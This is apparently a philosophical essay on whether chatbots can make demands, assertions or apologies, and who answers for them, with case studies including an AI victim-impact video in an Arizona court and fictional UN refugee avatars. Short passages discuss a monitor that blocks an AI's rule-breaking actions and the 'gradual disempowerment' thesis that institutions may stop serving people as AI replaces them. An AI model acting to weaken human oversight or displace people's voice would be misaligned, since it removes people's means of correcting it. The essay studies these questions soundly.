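In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, the philosopher Guido Löhr explains why he thinks this problem affects nearly everything chatbots say. If you tell a friend that the bank is open on Sundays, you owe it to *her* that this is true, and she can complain to you if it isn't. Promises and orders also create commitments between particular people. Löhr imagines a household assistant called Alexa 2.0, which takes about a year to adapt to its owner and comes with a warning that it will make mistakes while it learns. If it promises to buy you a new product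 as soon as the product comes out, and then doesn't, somebody seems to owe you an explanation.

Many philosophers say the company is speaking through the machine. Löhr accepts this for simple cases. If you order chocolate through Alexa and receive socks, Amazon owes you the chocolate. But he doesn't think Amazon has to answer for every false remark a learning system makes about the weather. Nobody at Amazon controlled the remark or could have predicted it, and a product that makes mistakes while it learns isn't defective. It seems absurd to hold the machine responsible, but nobody else is responsible either.

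Löhr concludes that either the machine isn't really speaking, and we have no words for what it does, or we have to broaden our idea of responsibility so that it can apply to machines. He prefers the second option.

A shop is answerable for what a trainee tells customers, even if nobody scripted him. A company that sells a talking machine could be answerable for its output in the same way. We also already have words for things that inform us without speaking. To take an example from *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (Almotahari, 2025), we say that a printer "says" the ink is low, but we don't think the printer is vouching for that claim.

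Almotahari, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, argues that language models can't give their word either. He thinks cooperative speakers respect their listeners, which means giving proper weight to what the listener wants from the conversation. People who do something together owe each other such respect, in his view, and someone who accepts it without returning it is "mooching". If language models had this respect for us, we would owe them the same. But you owe a chatbot nothing if you close the browser tab while it is answering, though you would owe a person an apology for walking off while they were in mid-sentence. Almotahari infers that models have no such respect for us and so can't make assertions in his sense, which involves passing on knowledge by giving one's word. We can still learn from them, perhaps as we learn from a reliable clock.

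The browser tab is weak evidence, because books are also full of assertions and you don't wrong an author by closing one mid-sentence. Almotahari could reply that readers aren't in a conversation with the author. Even so, what he says about assertion doesn't easily apply to demands, which needn't be cooperative. When the woman on the bus tells the man to move his boot, she doesn't care what he wants from the conversation, but she has to answer for her demand if the boot turns out to be someone else's.

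Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, call chatbots "proto-assertors" because their output shares some features of assertion but doesn't fully count as it. One could take a similar middle position on demands and call the assistant's reply a proto-demand, but we would still need to know who is accountable for it.

A chatbot can produce an apology, but *Chatbot apologies* (2025) argues that the apology can only be rote, because chatbots lack the linguistic and moral agency that a serious one requires. Van der Rijt and colleagues make a similar point about customer service. A chatbot can give the same refund and express the same regret as a sympathetic employee, but people who complain usually also want someone to acknowledge that they were wronged.

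Enzo Fenoglio, a computer scientist at University College London, argues that no improvement in language models' abilities will change this. His paper *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) borrows the American philosopher Robert Brandom's idea that conversation is a game of giving and asking for reasons, in which players keep track of what each has committed to and is entitled to say. To make a commitment, a player needs a position in the game, which means that others can challenge them, penalise them and withdraw their entitlements, and that they must bear the consequences. Language models produce moves that people assess, but they have no position of their own. Humans decide whether the words are correct, answer for them, and determine their practical effect.

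Fenoglio considers experiments by Lindsey that seem to count against this. Lindsey inserted representations of known concepts into a model's internal workings and asked the model about its state. The model could sometimes report the concept, though very unreliably. Fenoglio replies that even a reliable self-report isn't a commitment that others can hold the speaker to.

This explains why a cleverer objection from the assistant wouldn't by itself amount to a demand. But Fenoglio also says that humans confer standing within their own practices, which is harder to accept because slave owners conferred no standing on the people they enslaved, and those people were still entitled to object. He could answer that enslaved people already had a position, since they held one another responsible and the law punished them for crimes. By that reasoning, machines that held one another responsible might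 also have a position. Fenoglio resists this, saying that conventions that emerge among interacting models become norms only when humans take them up, but he leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems a position of their own.

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas held that speakers implicitly claim that what they say is true, that it is right by shared norms, and that they are sincere. Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, argues that chatbots make such claims only derivatively, through the texts they learned from. On this account, a chatbot's "You must leave the boiler on" would echo many demands that people have made of one another, none of which they addressed to this landlord.

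### Could an AI be a source of claims?

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think an artificial system could one day have standing, even if it felt nothing. They rely on the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that citizens are free and equal because they have two "moral powers". One is a sense of justice, the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation, apply them and act from them. The other is the ability to form, revise and pursue an idea of what makes a life worthwhile. Rawls called people with these powers "self-authenticating sources of valid claims", meaning they can make claims on their institutions in their own right.

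Neither power seems to require feelings. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar describe an artist who lives for her work and doesn't care whether she is happy. Her idea of a good life doesn't depend on how that life feels, so they see no reason why a system without feelings couldn't have one too.

One might object that nothing can be good or bad for such a system, just as showing a profit isn't good for a spreadsheet. They reply that this assumes a disputed theory of welfare, whereas Rawls wanted an account of citizenship that people with different theories could share. They add that if an agent can explain, defend and revise its aims, it would be paternalistic to tell it that achieving them does it no good. This gives followers of Rawls a good reason not to exclude such a system, but it is less clear that it shows anything can be good or bad for the system.

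The claims Howells-Whitaker and Lazar have in mind also differ from Darwall's demands. Rawls's citizens claim rights and resources from their institutions, while the woman on the bus wants one man to move his boot. But a sense of justice is close to second-personal competence, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar connect both moral powers to justification. A sense of justice enables an agent to justify itself to others, and the capacity for a conception of the good gives it aims that others can help or hinder, so they owe it a justification.

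So a system with only the first power would seem to be in the opposite position from a baby, who may have claims but can't make any. The system could do what it owed to others, and perhaps hold them to what they owed one another, but it would have no claim of its own to a justification.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't think that current systems have either power. They call the idea that one could pursue a conception of the good as a human does over a lifetime "presently fanciful". They also don't expect the powers to emerge by accident, and think someone would probably have to design a system for them, with a lasting memory and stable commitments. They think such a system would have standing whether or not people chose to recognise it. Fenoglio disagrees, holding that standing depends on a position in a shared practice.

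Their account of commitment may be too generous. They suggest that an AI could be reliably committed to justice partly because a separate component monitors it and blocks actions that break the rules. But a clerk doesn't become honest because his supervisor opens his letters and throws away the dishonest ones. They could reply that in an artificial system the monitor and what it monitors are parts of one agent. Even so, someone who wanted to hold that agent responsible would want to know whether it could see for itself why the blocked actions were wrong.

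Another possible argument for AI standing starts from blame. In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) argue that it can make sense to blame a self-driving car that puts quick journeys ahead of pedestrians' safety. By blaming it, people protest, show others what they care about, and start a conversation about how cars should behave. They may also stop relying on the car, and a suitable system could learn from their reactions. Blame probably can't make the car suffer, but Altehenger and Menges doubt that making wrongdoers suffer is valuable anyway. They conclude that we have some reason to blame AI systems, though other reasons may outweigh it, for example if blaming the car would lead people to excuse its manufacturer.

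The usefulness of blaming the car doesn't make it a member of the moral community. Altehenger and Menges point out that people also blame long-dead slave owners, and that this is worth doing although the dead can't answer. If blame can be useful even when its target can't answer, its usefulness doesn't show that the target can recognise a demand. Altehenger and Menges also leave open whether AI systems can be blameworthy. Darwall would say that the good effects of blaming the car are the wrong kind of reason to think that it is to blame.

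Altehenger and Menges write about blaming AI, but one can ask the same questions about an AI that blames others. The assistant's reproach could start a useful conversation between the landlord and his friends, though it would be a poor signal of what the assistant cares about. They say that human blame is informative partly because people blame quickly and find blame hard to fake, whereas a developer could presumably train a model to sound indignant about almost anything.

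### An AI as a bystander

Suppose engineers eventually build an AI that meets all of Darwall's conditions. It still couldn't demand the tenant's heating in the way she can. Darwall doesn't discuss this case, but the conclusion is an inference from his distinction between individual and representative authority:

1. Only the person to whom an obligation is owed has individual authority over it.
2. The landlord owes the heating to the tenant.
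3. So the AI has no individual authority over the heating, whatever its own standing.
4. If the AI is a member of the moral community, it has the representative authority that every member has.
5. So it can hold the landlord to his promise as any bystander can, but it has none of the tenant's special powers.

An AI more intelligent than any human couldn't release the landlord, since a very wise stranger can't release him either. The tenant might authorise the AI to act for her, but it would then be using her authority.

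The AI would have individual authority over wrongs done to itself. If the landlord had promised never to erase its memory, it could hold him to the promise or release him from it. He might also wrong the AI and the tenant at once, for example by forcing the AI to tell her falsely that the boiler had broken down. The AI could complain that he had made it lie, and the tenant could complain that he had deceived her. Even if the AI forgave him, he would still have to answer to her.

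Wallace would give an AI even less authority, because he thinks bystanders have none of their own. On his view, an AI could at most resent the wrong on the tenant's behalf, and only if it were capable of resentment.

An AI might also lose a bystander's standing, as people do, if it reproached the landlord and then helped another landlord to freeze out his tenant. But it may be unclear whether the same AI did both. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar note that artificial persons could split into identical copies, merge again, or go back to an earlier version of themselves. They ask how many votes such a being should have, and it is just as hard to say whether one copy loses its standing to blame because of what another copy did. The number of copies doesn't affect the tenant's powers, because bystanders can't release the landlord from his promise, however many of them there are.

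### What the assistant's objection is worth

Today's assistant probably doesn't have even a bystander's authority, but the landlord may still learn a great deal from its objection.

The assistant can give him facts, such as that he told the tenant by email he would keep the heating on until the end of March, and that her flat is now at nine degrees. How much he should trust the assistant about these facts depends on how reliable it is, but he can also check the email and the thermometer himself.

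An AI can give the landlord arguments. It might point out that the tenant took the flat because of his promise, and that he wouldn't accept it if she stopped paying rent to save money. He can assess this reasoning without knowing who or what produced it, because a bad argument would be no better if the tenant made it.

The assistant can also warn the landlord that he is about to violate someone's right. He then learns more than the temperature and the date of the email. He learns that the tenant has a claim to the heating and that the decision isn't his alone. The warning can also affect how much he is to blame. If he had honestly forgotten his promise, he might have had a partial excuse for switching off the boiler. Once the assistant has reminded him, he no longer has that excuse, and the tenant has more reason to resent him if he goes ahead. A carbon monoxide alarm can remove an excuse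 too, since a landlord who takes out its battery can't later say that he had no idea anything was wrong.

So the assistant's objection can be decisive. The landlord's promise bound him before the assistant replied, so if the assistant is right about the promise and he has no good answer, he must leave the heating on, even though the assistant had no authority to tell him to.

The objection still isn't a claim, just as a passer-by who says that an umbrella is yours hasn't claimed the umbrella. If the landlord ignores the assistant, he wrongs the tenant and owes the explanation to her. If he replaces the assistant with one that raises no objections, he still has to heat her flat. But if she releases him from his promise, he can switch off the heating, even if the assistant keeps objecting.

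## AI that speaks for wronged people or in their place

The tenant did not know that the landlord's assistant had objected to his plan. She could have an AI of her own, which might help her write to him or negotiate for her. Someone else could build an AI that imitates her. Any of these AIs might produce "You promised heating all winter", but the demand would not always be hers.

### Four ways to use an AI

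Suppose the tenant tells an AI what has happened and asks it for a letter. The AI drafts one, and she changes a line about the bedroom and sends it. The demand is hers because she has read it and decided to address it to the landlord, just as it would be if she had copied it from a book of model letters. If the letter includes a false claim that he lied about the boiler, she owes him an apology.

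But she does have to read it. An AI that writes politely might turn "Switch it back on" into "I'd be so grateful if you could look into this," which is a plea rather than a demand. It might also offer him a month without heating in return for lower rent. If she sends that offer unread and he accepts, he can fairly say she agreed, as he could if she had signed any other letter without reading it.

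The tenant could instead tell the AI to handle the whole dispute in her name, and to settle for an electric heater if it must. The AI is then her authorised spokesperson, and a deal within those limits changes what the landlord owes her. It could serve her better than a lawyer in one respect, because it can consult her about every offer for almost nothing, while a lawyer's fees for doing so would soon exceed the cost of the heating. Salkin imagined Martin Luther King having to choose between accepting a good deal at once and consulting Montgomery's bus passengers. An AI spokesperson that could put an offer to thousands of people in an hour would seldom face that choice.

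Having an AI speak for her also has drawbacks for the tenant. If a lawyer settles for less than she told him to accept, he wrongs her, and she can complain to him or to whoever licenses him. Today's AI probably can't answer to her in that way, so she needs a person or a company that will. The landlord may also find it easier to talk an AI out of her demand than to talk her out of it. If the AI makes him a surprisingly generous offer, he should check with her before relying on it.

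The person who receives the demand should know that he is dealing with an AI. SiliconANGLE (2025) describes a man representing himself in a New York appeals court who submitted a video of an AI avatar presenting his argument. He hadn't told the judges that the speaker was an avatar, and they rejected it, saying they did not appreciate being misled. The man was entitled to argue his own case and had chosen the avatar to do it for him. He could have avoided the deception by telling the judges.

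A third possibility is that the tenant has said nothing, and somebody uses an AI to work out what she would say. The landlord gives an AI three years of her emails and asks it to answer as she would if he left the heating off in February. It replies that she'll be at her sister's and he may as well save the money.

Even if that is exactly what she would have said, he still has to heat the flat. Her real preferences wouldn't release him from that duty until she told him about them, so an accurate prediction of them can't either. At most, the simulation gives him a good reason to ring her.

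A simulation could be more useful to someone who already has the authority to decide. If the tenant were in a coma, her guardian might consult it about what she would have wanted, much as doctors ask the families of unconscious patients. The guardian would still make the decision and would have to answer for trusting the simulation if it turned out to be wrong.

The landlord's own assistant is an example of the fourth use, in which an AI objects although nobody has asked the tenant. It doesn't pretend to be her or to have her permission. The table assumes she is alive and can decide for herself.

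| What the AI does | Who stands behind the words | Who can withdraw them | Who can release or forgive the landlord | Whom he must answer about the heating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts the tenant's complaint | The tenant, once she sends it | The tenant | The tenant | The tenant |
| Speaks as her authorised spokesperson | The tenant, within her instructions | The tenant, though she can't undo a deal already made | The tenant; the AI can release him if she has allowed it to, but on most views it can't forgive for her | The tenant, through the AI if she prefers |
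| Simulates her when she hasn't spoken | Whoever made or used the simulation | Whoever made or used it, though she can disown it | The tenant | The tenant; he owes the simulation nothing |
| Objects when nobody has asked her | Whoever set it up to object, if anyone will answer for it | Whoever runs it | The tenant | The tenant |

The first and third uses can be hard for a reader to tell apart, because a letter the tenant approved and a letter that imitates her may have the same words and the same name at the bottom. The difference matters most when she can no longer say whether she approved the letter.

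### An AI likeness in an Arizona court

In November 2021, Christopher Pelkey, who was 37 and unarmed, got out of his truck at a stoplight in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, and walked towards another driver's vehicle. The driver, Gabriel Horcasitas, shot him dead. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), a first jury found Horcasitas guilty, but those verdicts did not stand because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone. In 2025 a second jury rejected his claim of self-defence and convicted him of manslaughter.

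Before a judge passes sentence, people affected by the crime may make victim impact statements. PetaPixel's *Slain Man's AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025) reports that Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, struggled to write hers and thought of having her brother speak too. She wrote what she believed he would have said. Her husband, Tim, then helped make a video in which an AI likeness of Pelkey spoke her words in an imitation of his voice.

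The night before the hearing, Wales told her lawyer, Jessica Gattuso, about the video. In OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot* (2025), Gattuso says she hesitated because she had never heard of anyone doing this in an Arizona court. After watching the video, she felt the court should see it.

About ten relatives and friends spoke at the hearing on 1 May 2025, and the family played the video last. WBHM's *After an Arizona man was shot* quotes the opening, in which the likeness introduces itself as "a version of Chris Pelkey recreated through AI". It thanks everyone who has come, then tells Horcasitas that they probably could have been friends in another life and adds, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives." The video also included real footage of Pelkey and contained no request for a particular sentence.

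The family, speaking for themselves, had demanded the maximum sentence. The judge, Todd Lang, told them that they had let Pelkey speak from his heart "as you saw it", and added, "I didn't hear him asking for the maximum sentence." He said that he loved the AI and felt that Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" was genuine. He then sentenced Horcasitas to 10.5 years for manslaughter, the longest term available to him. Prosecutors had asked for nine years and the defence for seven.

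On appeal, Horcasitas's lawyer, Kristen Reller, argued that relying on the video had denied him a fair hearing. According to the Akron Legal News, her main points were that the video did not disclose who had written the words, that nobody had produced evidence that they matched Pelkey's views, and that Horcasitas had no real chance to rebut them. She also argued that the likeness made the words seem more authentic than they would have if a relative had read them aloud.

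The state replied that the video was reliable because Wales had been close to her brother and believed he would have said these things, and because they fitted a statement Pelkey had written, which his brother had read in court. According to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026), the state and the family also argued that the video was clearly credited to Wales and was no different from other videos that courts see at sentencing. Prosecutors added that Lang had not taken the video into account when choosing the sentence.

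Wales and two other people also took part in the appeal in their own right. The docket for *State v. Horcasitas* (Arizona Court of Appeals, 2026) lists them by their initials as crime victims represented by Gattuso. They filed a separate brief from the state's. Their lawyers noted that Arizona law doesn't require victims to disclose their statements in advance and lets them submit recordings.

### Why the court vacated the sentence

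On 30 September 2026, three judges of the Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but vacated the manslaughter sentence. They noted that no Arizona case had addressed an AI depiction of a victim as victim impact evidence. The closest precedent they discussed was *State v. Rose*, in which an Arizona court saw photographs of a murdered police officer's children at his graveside before sentencing the killer to death. The state's Supreme Court later thought the photographs came close to being unfairly prejudicial.

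The judges thought the video of Pelkey "crossed that line". The photographs in *Rose* had captured a real moment, whereas the video, they wrote, presented Pelkey and his thoughts as "created from the imaginings of the victim's sister". They accepted the video's genuine footage of Pelkey and objected only to the likeness.

The judges' main complaint was about attribution. If Wales had told Lang, "My brother would have forgiven you," he would have heard a sister's opinion and could have considered how well she knew her brother. Instead, the likeness said it as Pelkey, which the judges wrote "erases the interpretive distance" between what the family believed and what Pelkey thought.

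It also explains why the state's argument about reliability failed. Wales's closeness to her brother Pelkey is a good reason to take her opinion of him seriously, but it doesn't turn her opinion into his statement. At the same hearing, by contrast, Pelkey's brother read out words that Pelkey had written, and anyone who doubted him could have asked to see the text.

The judges also thought that disclosure couldn't solve the problem. The likeness had announced that it was AI, but it also called itself "a true representation" of Pelkey, and they concluded that "No disclaimer could cure that error." Evan Brown, a technology lawyer, explains in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair* (2026) that telling people the video is artificial does not correct the attribution of its words to Pelkey.

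Lang was an experienced judge, not a juror, and he plainly understood what he was watching. He said that the family let Chris speak "as you saw it". But moments earlier he had called the forgiveness "his" and "genuine". He may have meant only that it suited the man the other speakers had described. But if a judge who knows how a video was made can slip into talking about the dead man's forgiveness, a warning at the beginning offers limited protection. The warning in this case was also incomplete, because viewers learned from it that the face was artificial but not who had written the script.

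The judges had less evidence for their finding that the video had harmed Horcasitas. His lawyer had not objected at the hearing, so they considered only whether there had been a fundamental error. They conceded that the record doesn't show precisely how the video affected the sentence, but had no doubt that it "played a role". They held that the video made the sentencing fundamentally unfair.

The harm is odd, since the likeness had forgiven Horcasitas. Lang's remark about not hearing a request for the maximum sentence suggests that the video, if anything, favoured leniency. Lang also sentenced Horcasitas to more than two years for endangerment, over a shot that hit another vehicle, but let him serve the two sentences at the same time. Law360's *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* notes that this made his total time shorter than prosecutors had wanted.

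A video that shows a victim forgiving his killer can still make the crime look worse. In KYMA's *Arizona Court of Appeals orders resentencing in road-rage case* (2026), Wales said that she had wanted to humanise her brother and that it had worked. The loss seems greater when the court sees a warm, forgiving man speak than when it reads his name in a file. In Gault's *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (2026), Wales says that she meant to sway the judge, and asks whether anyone comes out of a film complaining that it was too powerful. The court objected that some of the video's emotional force came from the appearance that Pelkey was speaking. It couldn't have objected to emotion as such, because victim impact statements are supposed to move people.

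A week after the sentencing, Cassell (2025), in *Should a Killer's Victim Be Able to "Speak" at a Sentencing*, had called the video a useful innovation that courts should generally allow, within reasonable limits. Under the ruling, relatives can still do the other things Pelkey's family did: describe him, show films of him and say what they think he would have wanted.

Wales told Gault that she was prepared to stand up and read the same script herself, saying, "Chris's sentiment does not change. The delivery method will." Gault also reports that Lang is to pass the new sentence. A lawyer has warned the family that using AI again could lead to another appeal. As of early October 2026, the court had not set a firm date for the new hearing.

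### Accuracy and authority

The ruling could be read as support for Darwall's view that a claim's force depends on who makes it. The judges objected to presenting the words as Pelkey's when he had never said them, but nothing in their reasoning would stop Wales from reading the same words herself.

But someone who cared only about accuracy would agree with the court. A judge should ignore a forged letter even if the forger guessed the supposed author's opinions correctly, because the letter isn't evidence of those opinions. On this reading, the case was about how a court should find out what a dead man thought, not about who can forgive.

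If Pelkey had separately told a dozen friends that he would want to forgive anyone who killed him, the court could be fairly sure that the script was accurate. But on the view that only victims can forgive, the likeness still wouldn't have forgiven Horcasitas on Pelkey's behalf. At most, Pelkey would have forgiven him in advance when he spoke to his friends, and the video would have repeated it. If he had said only that he *would* forgive, he would have died before doing so.

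The judges had no reason to discuss whether it wronged Pelkey to have someone else forgive for him, because their task was to protect Horcasitas from an unfair sentence. If the video usurped something that belonged to Pelkey, the complaint was his, and nobody in the case made it for him. Even a living victim's forgiveness wouldn't have decided the sentence, because punishing a crime is up to the state.

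Wales kept her own claims separate from her brother's. Losing him made her a victim too, and the law recognised her as one. When she spoke for herself, she joined the rest of the family in asking for the maximum sentence. She forgave only in her brother's voice. When the ruling came, she asked, "Where are the rights for the victim?" She still has her own right to address the court, but no video could give her brother back the choice of whether to forgive.

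The case raises the question of what someone could authorise before dying. After making the video, Wales recorded nine minutes of herself talking and laughing, in case her family ever needs clear audio of her voice. The recording would let them make a better likeness of her, but it wouldn't make her the author of whatever they wrote for it. If she recorded a message, or wrote one for a likeness to read, the message would be her own, like a letter she had left with a lawyer. If she instead told her husband to have the likeness say whatever he thought best, he would be choosing the words, and she could never correct him.

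### A refugee who doesn't exist

Pelkey's likeness at least represented a particular man. In 2025, Eduardo Albrecht, a senior fellow at the United Nations University's Centre for Policy Research, worked with students on two AI characters who represented nobody in particular. Amina was a fictional woman who had fled the war in Sudan and was living in a refugee camp in Chad. Abdalla was a fictional soldier in the Rapid Support Forces, one of the sides in that war.

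The characters were animated avatars that people could talk with on a website, and they were meant to teach people about refugees and conflict. The project's paper also suggested that such avatars might eventually help an organisation "quickly make a case to donors". Many workshop participants who tried them reacted badly, and some objected that refugees "are very capable of speaking for themselves in real life". After the news site 404 Media reported on the project, Albrecht responded that he and his students were "just playing around with the concept" and weren't proposing that the UN adopt it.

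That answer is fair for the experiment itself. A student who asks Amina why she left Sudan may learn something, as a reader may from a novel about a refugee, and a mediator could rehearse a difficult conversation with Abdalla. Neither use requires anyone to think that a real person has made a claim.

An appeal to donors is different, because someone is asking for money based on what refugees need. Suppose a donor asks Amina what would help her most and she answers clean water. Women in the actual camp might say the same, or they might want a school or a guard on the road to the well. They would almost certainly disagree with one another. A survey would show how many gave each answer, but Amina has to give one answer at a time, in the first person.

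Better accuracy would reduce the risk that donors pay for the wrong thing. But even if Amina always gave the most common answer in the camp, no refugee would have used her to ask for anything. No one could correct her the way the tenant can correct a neighbour who speaks for her, either. If Amina says she's content to wait another year before going home, no refugee can reply, "That isn't what I said," because Amina doesn't imitate any particular person. Salkin's procedural complaint, that a spokesperson consulted nobody, applies in full.

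The workshop participants' objection was stronger still, because the people Amina represents are alive and can talk. An organisation with access to a refugee camp could use AI to translate what its residents say. Finding an interpreter, a quiet room and someone willing to talk might cost more than running an avatar, but the donor would then hear from a person who could say what the organisation had got wrong.

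### People who can't speak, or daren't

The case for AI voices is stronger when the people affected can't be asked. People who haven't been born can't attend a planning meeting, write to a newspaper or vote. Many decisions will affect them more than they affect anyone alive today, and the people making those decisions will be dead before future people can complain. Feinberg pointed out that although we don't know who these people will be, we know they will have interests that we can damage now.

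Human officials already try to speak for future people. A Welsh law of 2015, for example, created a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review what public bodies do and make recommendations. One proposal is to have an AI do similar work. It might, for example, take part in every meeting of a city council. If the council put off repairs to a sea wall, the AI would work out how much more the repairs would cost in 2070 and object on behalf of the people who would have to pay.

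This proposal has advantages. An AI could read every budget, whereas a commissioner with a small staff can examine only a few decisions. It also wouldn't need to win an election among people who would rather have lower taxes now. No one from 2070 could have come to the meeting, so the worry about Amina, that the people she stands for could have spoken instead, doesn't arise.

But an AI for future people would have even less to guide it than a guardian has. A baby's parents can at least see what makes her cry. Whoever builds the AI has to decide how much a loss in 2070 should count against a loss today, and whether future residents will care more about the beach or the harbour. If two groups of future people have opposed interests, the AI must choose between them or present both. The people it speaks for can't correct it until after the sea wall has failed or held.

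The AI also couldn't bargain away the claims of people in 2070, because they never gave it the authority to settle. Suppose the council offered to set up a research fund if the AI dropped its objection to the sea wall. The council might still decide that the fund is the best thing it can do for them, but the decision would be its own, and it could not tell their descendants that their representative had agreed.

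So the AI's objection, like the assistant's objection to the landlord, is best understood as a warning and an argument. Councillors can check its figures, and should change their plan if the objection is right. They can do this even though unborn people have not spoken.

The dead are a different case, since they once had opinions of their own. An AI could search a dead woman's letters and find that she had forgiven her brother in 1987, or that she had asked her children never to sell the house. It would then be helping people learn what she actually said. Pelkey's family could have used AI this way to look for his own remarks about forgiveness, and read any they found to the court with their dates.

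People who are afraid to speak can get more help, because they can authorise it. Suppose all ten tenants in the building are cold, and each fears that the landlord will refuse to renew the lease of whoever complains first. Each could privately tell the same AI to write to the landlord once six of them had agreed to insist on the heating. He would learn that six of his tenants were making a demand, but not which six. He might reasonably ask for proof that the six exist, and a lawyer or a housing charity could check the list without showing it to him. The demand would belong to the six tenants, even though it named none of them.

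People who speak and are ignored need a different kind of help. A good AI interpreter could have conveyed Lia Lee's father's accusation to the hospital staff in Merced, and their news to him. It would only have relayed his words, so the accusation would have remained his.

An AI could also help if an audience trusts it more than the people with the complaint. A landlord who thinks his tenant exaggerates may believe a calm report that lists temperatures. If he shared the prejudice of some of Drury's readers, he might also find software more credible than a woman. That would be a good reason to use an AI when the flat is freezing, but it wouldn't teach him to listen to his tenant, and he might begin to prefer complaints that don't come from tenants themselves.

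### When institutions answer the AI

Suppose a city decides to stop waiting for tenants to complain. It puts a thermometer in every rented flat and connects them to an AI that has read the leases. If a flat gets too cold, the AI writes to the landlord within minutes, reminds him of what he promised and gives him until evening to reply. If he does nothing, it sends an inspector. After two winters hardly anyone rings the city's complaints line, so the city closes it to save money.

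Most tenants would probably be pleased, because they wanted heating rather than an argument about it. Tenants whom landlords used to ignore have gained the most. Similarly, people already rely on health inspectors to close dirty kitchens before anyone falls ill, and don't think that diners have lost their dignity because they no longer need to complain of food poisoning.

Problems arise when a tenant wants something the system wasn't built to handle. One tenant's landlord keeps the flat at twenty degrees but lets himself in whenever he likes. The thermometer can't detect his visits, and the city has no one to take the tenant's call. Another tenant wants to release her landlord from his duty to heat her flat in February, but the AI keeps writing to him because the flat is cold. A third has her heating back and wants an apology for the week she went without it, but the AI records that the temperature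 is back to normal and closes the case.

The first problem is partly a lack of information, and engineers could add more sensors. The other two tenants want to do something that is theirs to do, and no sensor can do it for them. If the city has stopped dealing with tenants directly, they may still have the authority to release a landlord or call him to account, but no practical way to get anyone to respond. They would be in much the same position as Carbonell's claimants, even if nobody was prejudiced against them.

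*Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, gives a reason to expect institutions to drift in this direction. Governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AI comes to supply these instead, institutions will have less reason to serve people, even if no one intends this. The city, for example, used to need tenants to report which flats were cold. Once it can get that information from thermometers, it no longer needs the tenants' calls, and answering them is only an expense.

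Tenants can also put pressure on the city in ways that its AI can't. If officials ignore them, they can withhold rent, talk to a reporter or stand outside the town hall with their neighbours. Anderson thinks powerful people need this kind of resistance. The city owns the AI and controls how often and how strongly it objects. If landlords lobby for cheaper rules, officials can lower the threshold from eighteen degrees to sixteen, and the letters will stop. White Southerners in 1895 preferred a spokesman who asked for less, but they had to find one, whereas a city could adjust the AI it already has.

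A landlord who hears only from the system may also come to think of heating as something he owes to the city, like a tax, as someone in Feinberg's Nowheresville would. The tenants would still have their claims if Wallace is right that claims don't depend on anyone's making them. But their children might grow up in warm flats without learning that they could complain to a landlord, as opposed to reporting a fault.

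How bad it would be for AI to make people's demands for them depends partly on whether Feinberg was right to tie self-respect to claiming. Someone who has never needed to demand anything of her landlord may still make demands of her friends and colleagues, and respect herself. It would be much worse for people who deal mostly with institutions, such as prisoners, patients in long-term care and refugees in camps. If an AI raises every objection for them and another AI answers it, they may have no one to practise making demands of.

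None of this is a reason to remove the thermometers. But tenants need to be able to act for themselves, just as a diner who falls ill can still complain to the restaurant, sue it, or vote against the officials who hired a careless inspector. Except in an emergency, the city's AI could tell the tenant what it plans to say before it writes to her landlord, and ask whether she wants to add anything or deal with him herself. The city could also keep paying someone to answer the phone.
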